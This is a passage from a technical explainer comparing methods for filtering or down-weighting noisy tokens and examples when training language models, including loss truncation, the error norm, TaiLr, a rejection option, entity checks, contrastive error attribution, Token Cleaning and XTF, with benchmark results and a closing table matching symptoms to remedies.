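Here p is the probability of the target token and q is the probability of each other token. If p is 0.01, the loss is 4.6 whatever the values of q.

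| Where the other 0.99 goes | Loss | Error norm |
|---|---|---|
| Thinly over thousands of tokens | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Equally over three synonyms | 4.6 | 1.14 |
| All on one other token | 4.6 | 1.40 |

The error norm is at most √2, or about 1.41. Loss truncation treats the three cases alike, while a cutoff on the error norm removes the third first. This helps keep clean words that are hard to predict because several others would also fit, such as "house" where the model expected "building", "hotel" or "mansion".

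Li and colleagues tested two versions, one that drops the 10 percent of tokens with the highest norm and one with a fixed threshold of 1.35, 1.38 or 1.40. A token's norm can exceed 1.35 only if the model gives some other token a probability of about 0.9 or more. The model is never that confident early in training, so the fixed threshold drops nothing then and needs no separate hot start. When they trained GPT-2 Large from scratch, large norms began to appear after about 500 steps.

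In the translation test with untranslated sentences, the 10 percent version helped much more than loss truncation at high noise levels. The table shows the change in BLEU compared with ordinary training.

| Noise added | Loss truncation | Error norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| 20% | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| 30% | +0.9 | +2.7 |
| 40% | +0.4 | +2.1 |
| 50% | +0.8 | +3.8 |

At the highest noise level, the error-norm model scored 32.4, while ordinary training scored 28.6 on the same data and 36.5 on clean data. A third of the sentence pairs were noisy, but the filter dropped only a tenth of the tokens. Removing the first few English words of each copied sentence may be enough, because a model that never starts copying doesn't need to unlearn the rest. At the lowest noise level, both the filter and loss truncation hurt performance.

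The gains were smaller without added noise. On CNN/DailyMail, the 10 percent version raised ROUGE-1 from 42.19 to 42.63 with T5-small and left it unchanged with BART-base. Li and colleagues did not measure factuality in these experiments.

The error norm works well on untranslated text because the model confidently predicts a French word where the target has an English one. But when a date is invented, a model that has learned the Cochrane stock sentence spreads its probability over the twelve months, so the month has a loss of 2.48 but an error norm of only 0.96. A cutoff on the error norm would keep this token and drop words on which the model was confidently wrong. The method therefore works well for corrupted or mismatched text and poorly for details that the model can only guess. On the Gigaword headlines, however, the error norm separated unsupported tokens better than the loss did,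 so the developer should measure the AUC of both.

### Lower weights instead of a cutoff

A cutoff treats an example just below it as perfectly good and one just above it as worthless. Ji and colleagues replaced this step with a gradual weight in their method, TaiLr. It multiplies the loss of each token by

weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ) × p)

where p is again the probability of the target token. With γ = 0 every weight is 1, which is ordinary training, and with γ = 1 the weight is p itself. With γ = 0.1, a token at a probability of 0.5 keeps 91 percent of its loss, one at 0.01 keeps 9 percent and one at 0.001 keeps 1 percent. A minimum weight stops the method from ignoring almost everything at the start of training, when all probabilities are tiny.

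Because TaiLr gives no token a weight of zero, training on a hard clean example can still lower its loss, so the example is less likely to stay excluded permanently. But the weight depends only on p, so TaiLr can't distinguish hard tokens from noisy ones any better than loss truncation does. In tests by Li and colleagues, TaiLr raised BLEU by 1.7 points at the highest level of untranslated text, about twice the gain from loss truncation and less than half the gain from the error norm. On CNN/DailyMail, it lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.7 points with T5-small and by 1.3 with BART-base.

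### Letting the model reject a token

Cao and colleagues added one extra output to the model's vocabulary, which stands for rejecting the token. Let r be the probability of rejection, and let L be the log loss on the target token after the program rescales the other probabilities to sum to one. The loss becomes

loss = (1 − r) × L + α × (−log(1 − r))

The first term shrinks as the model rejects more, and the second grows. For a given L, the total is lowest at r = 1 − α/L when L is above α, and at r = 0 otherwise, so α works like a soft cutoff. With α = 1, the setting in most of their experiments, rejection lowers the total only where the loss is above 1, which corresponds to a probability below 0.37.

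The model has to set r without access to the target token, so the best r depends on its average loss in similar contexts. For the month in the stock sentence, the average is 2.48 and the best r is 0.60. This lets the model learn where the input doesn't determine the answer, which the error norm misses. In one XSum example about a cancer research centre, the reference summary gives the funding as £12.8m, but the article gives no amount. An ordinary BART model produced six candidate summaries with six different amounts, all wrong. The model with the extra output put most of its probability on rejection where the number would come.

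Cao and colleagues applied the new loss only to names, dates and numbers, after a first phase of ordinary training. When generating text, they also penalized candidate summaries that contained tokens with a high rejection probability r.

| Model on XSum | Factual by FactCC | Factual by DAE | False entities | New words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.8% | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
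| Rejection, no penalty | 26.1% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 28.1% | 45.1 |
| Rejection, penalty 2 | 29.3% | 42.6% | 11.5% | 28.1% | 43.4 |
| Rejection, penalty 5 | 32.3% | 43.4% | 10.8% | 29.0% | 41.4 |

Even without the penalty, the model made fewer errors than any of the example-truncated models and did no worse on ROUGE or copying. This is the best result on XSum among the methods here that keep all the data. Human judges comparing summaries of 150 articles preferred those from the model with a penalty of 2 in 39 percent of cases and the ordinary ones in 23 percent. They preferred the penalty model's summaries to those from token truncation by 32 to 26 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

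The main drawback is that the model also rejects true entities. Cao and colleagues tested it on 835 human-labelled entities from machine-written summaries. It rejected 78 percent of the false entities, but 13 percent of those that the article supports and 25 percent of those that are true but absent from the article. Raising α to 2 lowered the rejection rate from about 15 to 7 percent for all true entities and from 78 to 69 percent for false ones. They acknowledge that the method may reject clean targets that are difficult, such as a summary that requires arithmetic. The penalty also needs beam search, since with one candidate at a time the model's error rate was almost the same as the baseline's.

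### Checking the targets directly

If a program can recognise the error, the developer doesn't need the loss. Flores and Cohan used their entity check to clean the training data, deleting only the sentences with an unsupported entity in one method and the whole example in the other.

| Dataset | Examples at first | Left after deleting sentences | Hallucination rate | Left after deleting examples | Hallucination rate |
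|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 3,568 | 3,479 | 42.1% | 245 | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 1,397 | 907 | 7.0% | 857 | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 20,000 | 18,690 | 12.8% | 18,229 | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,113 | 285,160 | 32.0% | 187,465 | 66.7% |
| XSum | 204,045 | 110,754 | 70.0% | 110,745 | 69.3% |

On CNN/DailyMail, deleting sentences cut the rate to 32.0 percent, compared with 58.8 percent for loss truncation and 68.1 percent for ordinary training, and ROUGE-L rose from 29.9 to 34.5. This works because a multi-sentence target can lose one sentence and still be useful. XSum summaries are one sentence long, so both rules removed nearly the same 46 percent of the data. The rate on XSum fell by only about seven points, probably because the base model had already trained on the summaries that the check removed.

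Deleting whole examples barely helped on CNN/DailyMail, and the reason is less clear, since the remaining targets contain no unsupported entities either. Deleting sentences also shortens the targets, and shorter summaries may account for part of the fall. Flores and Cohan do not report the lengths, and each result comes from one run.

A strict rule works only as well as the check it relies on. On Cochrane, the check mistook some ordinary words for medical conditions, and deleting the flagged examples left only 245. Deleting only the flagged sentences kept almost every example, but the resulting model still put two different dates in its summary of the review with 34 women. The evaluation uses the same entity check as the cleaning, so it can't detect errors that the check misses.

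### Tracing errors back to the training data

Some errors follow a pattern that is hard to write as a rule. In *Contrastive Error Attribution*, Ladhak and colleagues start from the finished model's mistakes and look for the training examples that caused them:

1. Train a model on all the data and collect 5 to 20 outputs that contain the error.
2. Have a person correct each output with as few changes as possible.
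3. Starting from an early checkpoint, train one copy of the model for three to five steps on the corrected outputs and another copy on the wrong ones.
4. Compute the loss of every training example under both copies, and subtract the second loss from the first.
5. Train a small classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to score the whole dataset.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

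A high score in step 4 means that correcting the error made the training example less probable. The score doesn't depend on the absolute size of the loss, so the method can find recurring errors that the model predicts easily. In the planted-error test, it reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90 for the change from "Wales" to "Scotland", compared with 0.08 for text search. The method depends on comparing wrong outputs with corrected ones. For another planted error, leaving out that comparison lowered the area from 0.96 to 0.18.

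On real summaries from the *New York Times*, 18.05 percent of an ordinary BART model's outputs named a person who was not in the article. Removing 20,000 training examples lowered this to 11.90 percent, and removing 50,000 lowered it to 5.24 percent, while ROUGE-L fell from 44.54 to 42.51. The search for examples to remove started from 20 corrected outputs. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, five corrected outputs were enough to reduce the rate of semantic errors from 6.08 to 2.76 percent.

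For errors that a program can detect, filtering with that program is simpler and may still work better. Ladhak and colleagues also removed the 23,000 *Times* examples in which software found an unsupported person in the summary. The error rate fell to 7.14 percent and ROUGE-L rose slightly, to 44.94. On the restaurant data, handwritten rules lowered the error rate to 1.43 percent, although writing them required analyzing hundreds of examples. Contrastive attribution is most useful where nobody has such rules. It requires at least two full training runs and finds only the type of error that the corrected outputs illustrate.

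### Token filters for current language models

Most recent work on fine-tuning data concerns chat and reasoning tasks, where the problem is less often a false fact than a token that teaches the model nothing. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, score each token by how much its loss falls between a base model and a reference model that has already had some fine-tuning:

score = loss under the base model − loss under the reference model

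The filter keeps the 60 percent of tokens with the highest scores across the whole dataset. These made-up losses show how it differs from a cutoff.

| Token | Base loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random error | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard but learnable | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Recurring false statement | 4.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

A loss cutoff of 3 under the base model would drop the last three tokens. Token Cleaning drops the first two, so it keeps hard examples the model can learn. But it gives its highest score to the recurring false statement, which the reference model has learned from the same noisy data. This is a serious limitation for data like the Cochrane summaries. Fine-tuning the reference model only on trusted examples should avoid this, because those examples would not teach it the statement.

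Pang and colleagues tested two versions on 50,000 instruction examples that a language model had already selected for quality. The first uses a fixed reference model, made by fine-tuning the base model on 10,000 examples. In the second, the reference model continues to train on each newly cleaned part of the data and becomes the final model. The table shows average scores over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

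| Base model | All tokens | Random 60% | Fixed reference | Updated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 55.0 |

The first two Mistral figures are averages of the seven published scores. The paper prints 54.1 and 53.6 instead, which makes the gain look about twice as large as it is. Random dropping made little difference, so the ranking does add information. The gains are uneven, though. With the updated reference on the 3B model, TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.5 to 51.1 over four rounds, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.3 to 56.2. Pang and colleagues expected this because an updated reference reinforces what it is already good at and gets worse where it started badly.

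A stronger reference model isn't always better either. With the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference, the 3B model scored 39.2 on TydiQA, a question-answering test in many languages, compared with 52.6 with the paper's own fine-tuned reference and 49.6 when trained on all tokens. The larger model itself scored only 21.6 on that test, so it was probably a poor guide to which tokens mattered.

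*Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* describes a filter called XTF, published in February 2026, that needs no reference model. It computes three scores for each target token with the base model and drops the token if any one of them is too low:

- Importance is the attention that the model gives to the token, and the filter drops extreme low values.
- Novelty is one minus the probability of the token, and the filter drops every token that the model predicts with more than 95 percent probability.
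- Relevance measures how close the token's embedding is to the average embedding for the task. The filter groups these scores into clusters and drops the second lowest, because the lowest consists mostly of spaces.

XTF raised average accuracy across ten combinations of model and training method from 37.1 to 45.7 percent on school mathematics problems and from 30.4 to 37.1 percent on medical questions. Token Cleaning reached 41.0 and 33.7 percent in the same tests. In a smaller comparison, novelty was the most useful of XTF's three scores on its own, raising the average from 30.7 to 34.5 percent, while all three together raised it to 40.1 percent. Some baselines are weak, however. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 13.6 percent of the medical questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning.

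The novelty rule does the opposite of loss truncation. It removes tokens that the model already predicts with a probability above 95 percent, which means a loss below 0.05, and keeps the surprising ones, including invented months. XTF and Token Cleaning may therefore make fine-tuning more efficient without making the model more truthful. Neither set of experiments measured unsupported facts in summaries.

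### Separate cutoffs for different groups

When typical losses differ between groups, the developer can keep the loss and use one cutoff per group. In the mixture of sports reports and features described earlier, with 20 percent noise in each, dropping the 20 percent of the combined data with the highest loss removes about 51 percent of the noisy examples. Dropping the same share within each source removes 71 percent. The developer only has to store a separate list of recent losses for each source, which adds little overhead if the groups are large and known in advance. In a small group, the quantile is unreliable.

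Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) apply a related idea to types of error in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*. They trained small models to mark names in text, using labels written by large language models. Such labels can miss a name, mark an ordinary word as one, or put a name in the wrong category. Their method takes only the tokens where the small model's prediction differs from the label, groups them by the type of possible error, and fits a mixture of two curves to the model's confidence within each group. It then ignores the tokens that fall on the noisy side.

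As printed, the rule treats a label as clean when the model confidently disagrees with it, and ignores low-confidence disagreements. The error norm does the reverse. Anyone adopting the method should check the printed rule against the released code.

The table shows average F1 scores on clean test data for DistilBERT, a small language model, with three sets of labels for each dataset.

| Dataset | Ordinary | One threshold for all disagreements | Missed names only | Entity labels only | Both, with separate thresholds |
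|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (medical) | 69.6 | 64.4 | 70.7 | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| NoiseBench (news) | 73.7 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.1 |
| OntoNotes (mixed) | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

A single threshold never beat ordinary training, and it lowered the score by five points on the medical data. Using separate thresholds for both types of disagreement was also worse than no filter. Filtering only one type of error did help, but the right type depended on the labels. Missed names made up 49 to 63 percent of the errors in the medical data, where filtering them worked best. Merdjanovska and colleagues gained at most about two points on average this way. The best filter can also be identified only with clean test labels, so in practice a developer would first need to know which errors are common.

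### From diagnosis to remedy

The table lists the signs that may appear in a labelled sample and the method most likely to help with each. When two rows apply, the direct check is the better first choice because its mistakes are the easiest to see.

| What the labelled sample shows | What to try | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| A program can recognise the error | Delete the sentence, or the example if it has only one sentence | False alarms can remove most of a small dataset |
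| Wrong words have high loss, but noisy examples don't | Token truncation with a small drop fraction | Lower ROUGE, and no training on what to write instead |
| Only invented names, dates and numbers have high loss | Mean loss over entity tokens | Can make summaries much poorer, as on Cochrane |
| Many clean words have high loss because others would fit | Error norm | Keeps details that the model can only guess |
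| The inputs leave out details that the targets include | Rejection option | Rejects some true details and needs a modified model |
| Noisy examples have low loss and recurring wording | Contrastive attribution, if no rule can find them | Two training runs and corrected outputs for each type of error |
| Clean examples above the cutoff are hard but learnable | Token Cleaning with a reference model trained on trusted data | Keeps recurring errors if the reference has learned them |
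| The same clean examples stay above the cutoff in every epoch | Gradual weights, as in TaiLr | Noisy examples keep some influence |
| The AUC is higher within groups than overall | One cutoff per group | Unreliable quantiles in small groups |
| The AUC falls as training continues | Earlier truncation, with losses from a model that has not trained on the examples | An extra training run |
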